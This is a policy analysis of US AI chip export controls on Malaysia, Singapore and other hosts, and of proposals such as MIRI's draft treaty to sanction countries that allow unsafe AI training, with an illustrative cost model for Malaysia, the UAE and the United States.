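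Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani puts most of the responsibility on the operators. He says in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* that anyone who wants American chips has to follow American rules. He also says he has not seen documents proving that data centre tenants re-exported chips, and that his government learned of the new restrictions only from the media.

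The United States used targeted sanctions at about the same time. It blacklisted a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and several firms linked to Megaspeed, including three it described as Malaysian. Malaysia said only two of the three were Malaysian, but promised to tell data centre operators not to host or serve the blacklisted firms. This promise was more specific than a general commitment to comply, and the United States had made it easier by supplying the names.

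### Malaysia's economic risk

The bank CIMB estimated that, in its worst case, the restrictions could lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. It assumed a six-month disruption to data centre operations and a postponement of 25% of the capacity under construction, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Growth of 5%, for example, would fall to 4.81%, a loss of roughly $1 billion in output. CIMB thought that no other country in Southeast Asia had more to lose.

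The loss is small partly because much of the money spent on a data centre buys imported servers, which add little to Malaysian output. For the same reason, the figure understates the industry's importance to the government. Data centre and cloud projects made up 35% of the investments Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). The builders, landowners and utilities behind them would notice a postponement long before the average voter. CIMB's scenario also leaves out the import restrictions BIS has threatened, which could cost Malaysia much more.

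Compliance with the licence requirement may cost even less than the worst case. Second finance minister Amir Hamzah Azizan said Western companies dominate large-scale cloud computing in Malaysia and mostly use the capacity themselves. The American companies among them can keep importing chips under the exemption. Malaysia can therefore let the operators that depend on Chinese customers shrink without giving up its data centre industry. This makes its promises more believable than if Washington had demanded that it close sites.

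### A host that does not know who has the chips

On 1 December Johari told Parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States which companies were importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Customs officials wanted the information so they could register the chips and check whether anyone later shipped them elsewhere.

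Levinson's case for collective sanctions depends on the group knowing more than the punisher, but here the host was asking the punisher for names. Malaysia's permit rule did not help, because it covers chips leaving or passing through the country. A commentator quoted by Bernama in July 2025 noted that the rule did not primarily concern imports for domestic use.

Malaysian officials may have known more than they admitted, and asking Washington for a list also shifts some of the blame away from them if a smuggler is caught later. But an analyst at MBSB Research found the ministry's lack of data understandable, because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators know little themselves. A colocation company, which rents out space and power for other firms' servers, may not know who is using those servers from abroad.

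Malaysia can remedy its lack of information by ordering operators to keep records, and the sanction gives it a reason to do so. Until it does, the United States is likely to learn more from licence applications and exporters' monthly reports than Malaysia can learn on its own. If BIS passed on the names of buyers, Malaysian inspectors could visit their sites and count the chips. Without those names or a disclosure law of its own, Malaysia will find it difficult to do what the sanction is meant to make it do.

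Singapore had a similar experience with Megaspeed. It began investigating the company in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was interested in it too. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, says in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that investigators got very little information from Supermicro, the American server maker they believed was involved in the deals. They told their US counterparts, but according to Singapore's home affairs ministry, the US Justice Department and FBI did little to help. A host that asks for help and gets little has less reason to expect better treatment for cooperating, even if US prosecutors had good reasons to withhold evidence from a separate investigation.

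### Responses in Singapore, among operators and in China

Singapore's government has been more cautious than Malaysia's. In a joint statement on 17 November, two ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and looking for ways to secure "trusted access" to chips for Singaporean firms. The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* also quotes their warning that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws. The statement promised no new law, but Singapore had already used existing law in February 2025, when it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying about where servers would end up.

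CIMB judges that Thailand and Indonesia have less at stake than Malaysia. Brazil is outside the Southeast Asian rental market and has a much larger economy than Malaysia, so the licence requirement alone probably gives Brazil's government less reason than Malaysia's to build a new inspection system.

Operators mostly expect limited trouble. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, Singtel, Singapore's largest telecom company, says its AI cloud serves only customers in Singapore, mostly public agencies and researchers. It has installed 4 of the 6 megawatts it plans there, and will work with the government to get licences for new chips. Digital Realty, an American company, thinks it may gain an advantage over local competitors, but expects to choose customers for its next Singapore site more carefully. Both companies have a commercial reason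 to reassure investors, and neither depends on renting chips to Chinese AI companies, so operators that do would be a better test.

China has promised countermeasures without saying what they will be. Its companies could respond by smuggling more chips, buying more from Huawei or asking Beijing to release the H200s held up in Hong Kong. Beijing wants them to buy Chinese chips, so it may not mind if renting American ones abroad becomes harder. In that case the rule would deny Chinese developers some computing power while helping their government's plan for self-sufficiency.

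### Evidence to look for by mid-2027

The first useful evidence should come soon after 17 February 2027, when operators that rent computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies will need a licence to continue. BIS seldom publishes individual licence decisions, so the evidence will probably come from operators' financial reports and from Chinese companies that have to move their work. If several large operators end Chinese contracts or leave capacity empty, the rule will have denied China some computing power. If the contracts continue under new parent companies in, say, Japan or the Gulf, the rule will mostly have added legal work.

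In Malaysia, the text of the data centre bill will matter more than further promises to comply. The bill would need to give inspectors access to customer records as well as chip counts, and set penalties large enough to outweigh the profits from renting to a prohibited customer. A register of importers would count as a verified change if officials had checked it against the servers in the data centres. So would a prosecution in the Megaspeed case based on evidence that Malaysian investigators had found.

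Trade statistics for the first half of 2027 can partly show whether smuggling has fallen. A smaller gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments would suggest that less hardware was leaving illegally, provided that a similar gap did not open with Vietnam or another neighbour. Trade statistics do not capture the renting of chips, because rented chips do not move.

Even a sharp fall in Chinese renting would not show that pressure on the five hosts had worked. The renting control applies worldwide and works through chip suppliers and operators, so Chinese companies might lose access in Malaysia without help from its government. Comparing the five with hosts that face only the renting control, such as Japan and India, would help separate the effects. If Chinese renting falls about equally in both groups, the country-specific licence requirement probably added little. A larger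 fall in the five countries would be better evidence that the requirement had an effect, although BIS chose them because it thought the problem was worst there, and renting would have had further to fall anyway.

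## Proposals to sanction hosts of unsafe AI training

The November rule penalises five countries because Chinese companies may be using American chips there, whatever the purpose. The proposals in this section would penalise a host for unsafe training, or for having no laws against it. Unsafe training here means AI training that breaks the limits or safety conditions of an agreement or a law. None of the proposals is in force. They differ most in who would judge the host and how the host could get the penalty lifted.

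| Proposal | What counts as a violation | Who judges | Main penalty | How the penalty ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification (2023) | Weak national oversight of civilian AI | A new international organisation | Bans on AI-related imports from the host and chip exports to it | The organisation certifies the host |
| Chip-access agreement (2025 version) | Staying outside the agreement or exceeding its training cap | The members, partly through controls in the chips | No advanced chips | The host accepts the cap |
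| US Senate bill (2026) | Lacking laws comparable to those the bill demands at home | The US Commerce Department | No hardware for AI data centres | The host passes comparable laws |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft (2025) | Training above a limit, hidden chips or banned research | The United States and China together | No AI chips for non-members, then wider sanctions, then force | Non-members join; the draft sets no terms for ending wider sanctions |

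### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. It would set minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI and check whether each government enforced them. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could ban exports of specialised chips to those jurisdictions. The organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so a government that did not impose them could lose its own certificate.

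The organisation would only have to prove that the government could not stop someone from training a dangerous model, not that anyone had trained one. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign governments' safety oversight, and airlines from a country with a failing grade cannot add flights to the United States, even if their own planes are safe. It downgraded Malaysia in November 2019 and restored the rating in October 2022, after the Malaysian regulator had fixed its shortcomings. Malaysian airlines had hardly any flights to the United States, so the damage to the country's reputation probably mattered more than the penalty.

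The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can recognise a server, but cannot tell from a box of rubber gloves whether the manufacturer used an AI system to plan its shifts.

### Chips in return for joining

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) would require countries to accept a cap on training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, the total arithmetic steps in a run) to get advanced chips. Controls built into the hardware would help enforce the rules. Aguirre expects these controls to prevent cheating by companies and even countries, while sending inspectors only basic usage data. If they worked, the chips would stop a tenant's prohibited run without the host having to detect it.

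*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar Secure Chips Agreement. Members could not use their best chips for excessively risky training, and countries outside the agreement would have only limited access to such chips. The first step would be a registry that gives each chip a unique number and tracks it from factory to destruction. Malaysia's trade minister had to ask Washington for a list of chip importers, which such a registry would have provided.

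Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the US Senate in March 2026, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed a set of safeguards. Section 4 would also require the Commerce Department, from the day the bill became law, to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws.

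Those laws cover much more than safe training. They would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses, spread AI companies' wealth, protect the climate, keep electricity bills down and let communities reject data centres. A country with a strict training limit but no policy on job losses might still be subject to the ban. The bill does not specify how similar a foreign law must be, and it gives other countries no time to adapt. The United States does not have these laws yet, so at first the ban would apply to practically every country. Unlike the November rule, the bill does not exempt American companies, so Microsoft could not equip a new site in Johor.

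### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has long warned that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. Under the draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is willing to do this yet.

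The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and, for models that already exist, further training above 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with older chips, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3 in 2024, so the ban would cover a run of that size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in writing. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. The draft also bans research into more efficient training, because the computation needed for a given level of capability has been falling by about two-thirds each year.

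The difference between MIRI's limit and Aguirre's cap matters a lot for chip sanctions. The times below are based on Scher and colleagues' assumption that H100s do 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 757 (the most that fit under the November rule's threshold) | 15 days | 42 years |
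| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 117 days |

A country with 757 smuggled H100s could break MIRI's limit in about two weeks, and smugglers have moved hundreds of times that many chips into China. Withholding new chips would therefore not be enough, so Scher and colleagues also want governments to find existing chips. Chip sanctions could enforce Aguirre's cap much more easily, since even 10,000 smuggled chips would take more than three years to exceed it. But that cap allows far more capable models, so it offers less protection if such models are dangerous.

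Members of MIRI's agreement would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside it. Non-members would also need authorisation for ordinary chips made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which include the processors in phones and laptops. If a government stayed out to protect its AI industry, the country's electronics factories could have to wait for permits, even if nobody there had ever trained a dangerous model. Companies there could still rent AI chips in member countries under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues mention that the coalition could ban this too.

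An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus whether a member had broken the rules, so either country could block a finding against itself. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a slightly earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). That draft has nearly the same training limits but a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. Most decisions need only a majority, so the United States or China could lose a vote. This is fairer to smaller hosts but gives the two largest less reason to sign.

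### The order in which penalties escalate

Under MIRI's draft, a member facing a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If that did not settle the matter, the council could send inspectors, whom the country would have to admit within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, order the country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber operations and chip seizures to military force.

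Members could take protective actions against both members and non-members, but only as a last resort. Except in emergencies, they would first have to try other means, such as trade or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft does not rank these. *Article XII* of the book's treaty is almost identical, but its council would also have to report to all members on whether each action was justified. In both versions, a single member could act on credible evidence, and the council would review the action afterwards.

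Both texts state when protective actions must stop, for example once officials certify that the dangerous activity has ended, or the host has surrendered its chips. The state taking action must announce its conditions publicly. But neither article on protective actions sets such terms for the economic sanctions that should come first. A host under sanctions might not know which concession would end them, as happened with Iraq in the 1990s. Requiring a similar public statement for sanctions could easily fix this.

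The timing problem is harder to fix. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the training limit in under three hours, while trade sanctions usually take months to cause economic harm. Sanctions might deter the next run or persuade a host to admit inspectors, but they could not stop a run that had already begun. A government convinced that one run could kill everyone would also be unlikely to wait for sanctions to work. It might invoke the emergency exception immediately, in which case the draft's order of penalties would matter very little.

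### What drew countries into the Montreal Protocol

The usual precedent for restricting trade with non-members is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A country that stayed out could hope to avoid the cost of substitutes and attract factories that wanted to keep using CFCs. The protocol's trade rules took away much of this advantage. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, from non-members, which gave countries that hoped to export these products a good reason to join.

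The members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' proposed ban on imports made with AI would face the same difficulty, because the finished product usually shows no trace of how a company made it.

Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. In *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996), Duncan Brack says the trade rules helped bring in South Korea, which had a growing CFC industry and depended heavily on exports when it joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because the UN does not treat it as a state, but it followed the phase-out to protect its exports. The protocol allowed members to exempt non-members from the trade rules if they complied fully. An AI agreement would need a similar arrangement for Taiwan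 because of its chip foundry. Scher and colleagues propose one modelled on the nuclear inspections Taiwan already accepts.

China and India are weaker evidence that the trade rules worked. Both stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until its members agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs. The new fund had $160 million for its first three years, and would get up to $80 million more if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, so money probably mattered to them at least as much as trade. DuPont and other chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made it cheaper for everyone to give up CFCs.

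Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the Montreal Protocol's trade threat was credible because so many important producers and buyers had already joined, so staying out meant losing most of the market. A coalition that included the main chip suppliers would start in an even stronger position, since many countries could build a CFC plant but very few can make an advanced AI chip. But its members would have to give up more. A refrigerator with a substitute chemical still keeps food cold, whereas a country that gives up frontier training has no equivalent substitute, even if it can buy access to existing models.

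### Blaming the host for a tenant's run

The Montreal Protocol also shows that violations are easier to attribute when they leave physical evidence. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since 2012, although all members should have stopped making it by 2010. Scientists later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly to two provinces. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again without sanctions.

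Satellites can detect a large data centre from its power lines and waste heat, but they cannot identify the customer or the model in training. A company based in one country may rent from an operator based in a second and use chips in a third. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would hold all three governments responsible. It bars members from letting anyone in their jurisdiction exceed its limits, and its ban on assisting prohibited research expressly covers hosting. This prevents governments from avoiding responsibility by blaming one another, but a host could face sanctions for a run its officials did not know about.

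A fairer rule would penalise the host for its own actions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that an agreement could define a country's refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation. A government decides whether to admit inspectors and require customer records, so the coalition could hold it to those duties without having to prove what a tenant had trained.

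Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify how large groups of chips are used. Security features in the chips could log their work, network taps could intercept the data passing between them, and sensors could measure things like power use. The other three rely on national intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. These three could begin with little preparation, but the technical methods need considerable research before they could withstand a state determined to cheat. Until then, inspectors would often be unable to confirm their suspicions.

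Suppose inspectors examine 100 data centres, each in a different country, and one has hosted a banned run. If their methods catch 90% of violations but wrongly flag 5% of innocent sites, they will flag about six sites, about five of them innocent. Imposing a trade embargo after every flag would therefore mostly punish countries that had not hosted a banned run.

Baker and colleagues discuss partial penalties for such ambiguous findings. For example, a coalition could delay a host's next chip shipment until a second inspection and save broader sanctions for a confirmed violation. Partial penalties can also improve deterrence. If a guilty host has a 30% chance of a clear finding and a 40% chance of an ambiguous one, imposing half the penalty for an ambiguous finding raises the expected penalty from 30% to 50% of the full penalty. Innocent hosts would sometimes be penalized too, so partial penalties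 should be easy to reverse. The coalition can still deliver delayed chips, but an embargo may bankrupt companies before the coalition admits its mistake.

Good verification would also weaken the case for collective sanctions. Baker and colleagues argue that checking how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on whole countries, which also block harmless uses. A coalition that could see which tenant broke the rules could act against that tenant. Without that information, it would have the strongest reason to penalise the whole host, but it would also be least certain that anyone there had broken the rules.

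### Members who would profit from breaking ranks

A member that secretly tolerated banned training could earn money from it or gain a lead in AI while the others kept to the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on covert projects and billions more on deceiving inspectors, because they might expect very large benefits.

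Members also have a reason to leave sanctions to others, because every country that joins an embargo loses trade, while a country that stays out can take over the business. Trager and colleagues try to prevent this by making a state's own certificate depend on whether it enforces the bans. The threat would work against a small member, but the organisation might hesitate to decertify a large economy, just as FATF hesitates to put one on its lists. Under MIRI's looser draft, the council can only call for sanctions, and no member has to impose them.

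Chip bans are easier to maintain than general trade sanctions because only ASML and a few other companies need to comply. Two or three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory, for example. A general embargo would need the cooperation of dozens of governments, most of which would have little to do with AI. Under MIRI's draft, a technical body would also have to authorise and track every chip sale, so a member could not secretly supply a sanctioned host.

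The chip ban would weaken if a country with its own chipmakers did not join it. Huawei cannot meet demand at home, but it could easily spare a friendly government a thousand chips, enough to exceed MIRI's limit within weeks.

### Whether trade law allows it

Research on AI agreements has mostly focused on detecting violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, distinguishes between an agreement's rules, the institution that penalises violations, and technical tools such as chip tracking, but analyses only the technical tools. It does not address the legal problems, some of which have already come up in ordinary trade disputes.

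World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid a member to ban imports or exports, or to treat one member's goods worse than another's. The rules allow exceptions for measures necessary to protect human life, for conserving natural resources and for essential security interests.

The closest precedent for jurisdictional certification is a dispute over shrimp. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States had applied the ban. The United States had in effect required other countries to copy its rules, had rejected shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats used turtle-safe nets, and had negotiated seriously with some governments but not others. The United States then began to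 accept foreign programmes that were comparably effective, and it won in 2001 when Malaysia challenged the revised version.

Certification of AI oversight might pass the same test if the organisation accepted different kinds of regulation and negotiated with every country. Sanders's bill requires "comparable" laws, but it would impose the ban before any negotiation. MIRI's draft would be harder to defend, because it denies chips to non-members even if their laws are just as strict. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by exempting non-members that complied, and no country brought a formal trade complaint against its restrictions.

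A government sanctioning a host would probably rely on the security exception in WTO rules. The United States maintains that each country can decide for itself when the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected this view in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, and held that it could check whether there was a war or another emergency in international relations. An unauthorised training run in a friendly country might not qualify as such an emergency.

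A WTO ruling might make little practical difference. The Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear new appeals since December 2019, so a country that loses a case can usually block the result by appealing. China filed a complaint about the US chip controls in December 2022, and the US kept tightening them. A UN Security Council decision would give sanctions a much firmer legal basis, because trade rules make an exception for obligations under the UN Charter. But any of the council's five permanent members could veto it.

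### People who had no part in the decision

In *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999), the philosopher Joy Gordon compared broad economic sanctions to a siege. Both put pressure on rulers by hurting a whole population, and the people with the least money and power usually suffer first. A nurse in a host country has no say in what a foreign company trains at the local data centre, and may not benefit from it. Sanctions that raise the price of her food would make her suffer in order to put pressure on people she cannot influence.

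Defenders of sanctions can reply that nobody is entitled to buy another country's AI chips. This argument works fairly well for a narrow chip ban, since an ordinary person in the sanctioned country, such as a nurse, loses at most a possible future benefit. It works less well for the restrictions on ordinary chips in MIRI's draft, and hardly at all for a trade embargo that destroys existing jobs.

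Defenders also reply that the stakes justify the harm. If a training run could kill everyone, the people harmed by sanctions have as much reason as anyone to want it stopped. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. But exceeding their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is weak evidence that a particular run is so dangerous. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025, and none caused a catastrophe. They deliberately set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. That is a reasonable ground for a low limit, but it does not justify imposing severe hardship on a population each time someone exceeds it. High stakes also justify a sanction only if it is likely to stop the training, which is doubtful if the developer can move elsewhere.

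Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would set the limits, could veto findings against themselves and could amend the agreement without other members' consent. The people most exposed to sanctions would live in countries with little say over the rules. The larger council in the book's version would reduce this unfairness. So would a fund like the Montreal Protocol's, which could pay for inspectors in poorer host countries before anyone considered punishing those countries for lacking them.

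### Leaving the agreement

A host that expects sanctions might withdraw from the agreement. MIRI's draft would require it to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its larger chip clusters under supervision. It would remain exposed to protective actions after leaving. These terms should prevent a country from importing chips as a member and then leaving with them, but a government that left to train a banned model would have a strong reason to refuse to give up its chips. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and has kept its weapons despite UN sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as remote switches that would let other members permanently disable the chips, but leave them out of the agreement.

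Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, would make it easier to leave the agreement, and recommends an initial term of five years and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke is mainly concerned that a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to catch up with the members. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so members bound by a longer notice period might fall behind before they could respond. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause. A coalition that effectively kept chips from non-members would therefore also give its own members less reason to insist on a right to withdraw.

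The agreement's five-year term creates a different problem for sanctions. A host penalised in the fourth year could wait for the agreement to end, which might happen a year later if the members failed to agree on what should follow. The coalition could continue the penalty after the term ended, until the host admitted inspectors. But its members would then be free to do the same kind of training themselves, and many would probably see little point in continuing to punish the host.

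## What a sanction would have to cost three different hosts

A host that expects a coalition to lose interest may simply wait, so a large penalty can fail if nobody believes it will last. The test below combines this with the other considerations from the earlier cases. It is this reference's own illustration, not an established formula. A host yields if

q × (1 − e) × a × L > B

- q is the chance that the sender imposes the sanction and keeps it up.
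- e is the share of the sanction that the host evades, for instance by smuggling chips.
- L is the jurisdiction's loss, counting only what it could avoid by complying.
- a is the share of that loss felt by the people who decide.
- B is what those people gain from continuing.

L and B both cover one year. If the deciders' share of the gain equals their share of the loss, a cancels out. It matters when the sanction mainly hurts one group and the conduct benefits another that is closer to power.

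| | Malaysia | UAE | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | End large chip rentals to Chinese companies | End very large training runs | End very large training runs |
| q | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| e | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| a | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| L | $1.04 billion | $5 billion | $326 billion |
| Pressure on the deciders | $200 million | $640 million | $5.7 billion |
| B | $165 million | $1 billion | $80 billion |
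| Result | Yields, narrowly | Refuses | Refuses |
| What would change the result | A bigger demand | q above 31% | q above 70% |

All the percentages in the first four rows of numbers are assumptions, and the dollar figures are based on rough estimates. The test is better at showing which input matters for each host than at predicting what any government will do.

### Malaysia

CIMB's worst case for Malaysia is a loss of 0.19 percentage points of growth, or about $1.04 billion on a 2026 GDP of $547 billion. The US licence requirement is already in force, so q is high, though a later administration could drop it. Ordinary voters would hardly notice a loss of this size, because the government's growth forecast for 2027 runs from 4.2 to 5.2%, a range about five times as wide (The Business Times, *Malaysia unveils tax relief measures, wider income reforms*, 2026). Builders and landowners would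 notice, however, and the prime minister must hold an election by February 2028. The 30% for a is a guess at the combined effect of these factors.

The gain from continuing, B, is harder to estimate. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that Malaysian data centre construction contracts reached a record $4.4 billion in 2026. Analysts attribute 30 to 45% of the country's data centre capacity to Chinese demand, according to the same newspaper's *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres*. At the midpoint of that range, about $1.65 billion of the contracts would depend on Chinese customers. If a third of this money stays in Malaysia as wages, profits and taxes, and the deciders feel 30% of that third, B is $165 million. This estimate leaves out rent and electricity sales, which would raise it.

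Malaysia's central bank puts the Chinese share much lower, at 13% of 120 data centre companies (The Straits Times, *Malaysia says growth stronger than expected but AI risks loom*, 2026). That would reduce B to $57 million. But the central bank counted companies, and a building owned by an Australian firm can be full of Chinese tenants. At the top of the analysts' range, B is $198 million, and the result is nearly a tie.

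The size of the demand matters more than any of this. If the United States asked only for customer records and inspections, which would cost the deciders $50 million a year, the pressure would be four times what it needed to be. If it asked Malaysia to stop building data centres altogether, B would be about $440 million, and L would have to reach $2.3 billion, or 0.4% of GDP. Even in CIMB's worst case, the chip rule would not cost that much, but the import restrictions BIS has threatened might.

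CIMB's figure probably overstates the pressure, because the worldwide control on renting will drive away some Chinese customers whatever the Malaysian government does. If half of the loss is unavoidable, the pressure falls to $100 million, which is too little to make Malaysia give up Chinese rentals but still enough for customer records. But Morgan Stanley expects the damage to last longer. Mint's *Morgan Stanley Sees Asean Stock Opportunity Despite US Chip Curb* (2026) reports its estimate of about 0.2 percentage points off growth in both 2027 and 2028. If that means 0.2 points each year, output in 2028 would be 0.4% lower than otherwise, and the loss over two years would be about $3.3 billion, while B would only double.

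Morgan Stanley thinks that American customers may fill some of the gap left by Chinese ones, though it is unclear how quickly. That would make the sanction less painful and compliance cheaper. US companies accounted for about 30% of the 8.4 gigawatts of power supply agreements that Malaysian data centres had signed by June, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*, but it is less clear who uses the rest.

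Banks may be the most effective source of pressure inside the country. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026) reports a model, cited by the French bank Natixis, in which a cluster of Nvidia B200s bought mostly on credit must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. Losing a single tenant can therefore leave an operator unable to pay its lenders. Southeast Asian banks hold 31% of the $48 billion in syndicated loans raised for the region's data centres since 2023. The Business Times reports that lenders including Citigroup and Standard Chartered are now asking operators who uses their chips. Banks do something similar after FATF lists a country, and their questions could produce the customer information that Malaysia's trade ministry lacks.

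### The United Arab Emirates

If the United States withheld chips from the UAE, G42's 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster would be the first thing at risk. The Carnegie Endowment's estimate for a year's delay at a 100-megawatt data centre, scaled up tenfold, gives an L of $5 billion. The estimate was for a US site, so it is only a rough guide for Abu Dhabi. Suppose a quarter of the cluster's value comes from very large training runs, which the ruling family would have to give up if it complied.

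The family and its companies would bear most of the loss and receive most of the gain, so *a* cancels out, and the family should yield if *q* × (1 − *e*) exceeds a quarter. If G42 can evade 20% of the sanction, the family should yield once it thinks the chance of a lasting cut-off is above 31%.

It probably puts the chance lower than that at present. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has promised the UAE continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to the agreed security terms, and that officials have called this promise "ironclad". The promise is not a law, and the United States can revoke a licence without notice. But Chavez argues that breaking a commitment made publicly and repeatedly would be damaging. A cut-off would also hurt OpenAI and the other American companies in the campus project. The agreed terms are meant to stop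 chips leaking to China, so a limit on training would be a new demand.

The expiry of G42's licence exemption in April 2027 could raise q considerably. If BIS made a training limit a condition of renewal, the US government could carry out the threat by letting the exemption expire, without having to announce a sanction against a partner.

Moving the work abroad would make a cut-off less effective. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* describes a February 2025 agreement between France and the UAE on a 1-gigawatt AI data centre for the UAE in France. If G42 could use that site to avoid half of the loss, q would have to exceed 50%. This assumes the United States would let the chips go to France, which it might refuse.

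### The United States

The United States holds most of the world's AI compute, so a coalition that wanted to limit training worldwide would have to change American policy. The country attracted $159 billion in private AI investment in 2025, according to Just Security. Investors presumably expected to at least recover their money, so this can serve as a low estimate of what the country gains from a year of AI development. Some of the money pays for work other than very large training runs, but the figure also leaves out military advantages and what the large cloud companies spend from their own funds. If the president, Congress and the companies that influence them feel half of any gain or loss, B is about $80 billion.

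A cut-off of foreign chips that cost 1% of US GDP would mean a loss of $326 billion. That number is a guess, but tripling it would raise the pressure only from $5.7 billion to $17 billion. The pressure is low mostly because q is low. If American leaders thought a cut-off was at least 70% likely, the same loss would be enough to make them yield. Foreign suppliers could probably hurt the United States badly enough, but they seem very unlikely to do so.

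| Possible sender | What it could withhold | What it would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Nearly all finished AI processors | US arms and possible help against China; its largest export market |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | US troops and nuclear protection; one of its two largest export markets |
| Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals and some chipmaking tools | US troops and nuclear protection; one of its two largest export markets |
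| Netherlands | Extreme ultraviolet machines, spare parts and repairs | NATO protection; parts that ASML makes in California |

A Dutch ban on sales to the United States would not affect the Taiwanese factories that make most American AI chips, and neither would a Japanese ban on chemical sales there. South Korean memory also goes to Taiwan, where it is assembled with the processors. These three governments would have to cut off Taiwan as well or persuade it to join them, and Taiwan depends on American protection more than any of them does. A Taiwanese embargo would hurt American developers within months, but it would also deprive Taiwan's largest company of its best customers and might leave the island to face China alone.

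If each of the four governments had an even chance of joining and holding out, and each decided independently, all four would do so about 6% of the time, which is the basis for a q of 5%. Their decisions would not be independent, though, because each would be more willing to act if the others did. Taiwan could also impose an embargo without the others, but then it would face the American response alone.

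The United States could respond faster than the embargo would take effect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and Anthropic complied by disabling them for everyone, as Chavez recounts. The order concerned a security flaw, not sanctions, and the government later reversed it, but it showed how quickly governments and companies abroad can lose American AI services. The same powers cover cloud computing and software updates.

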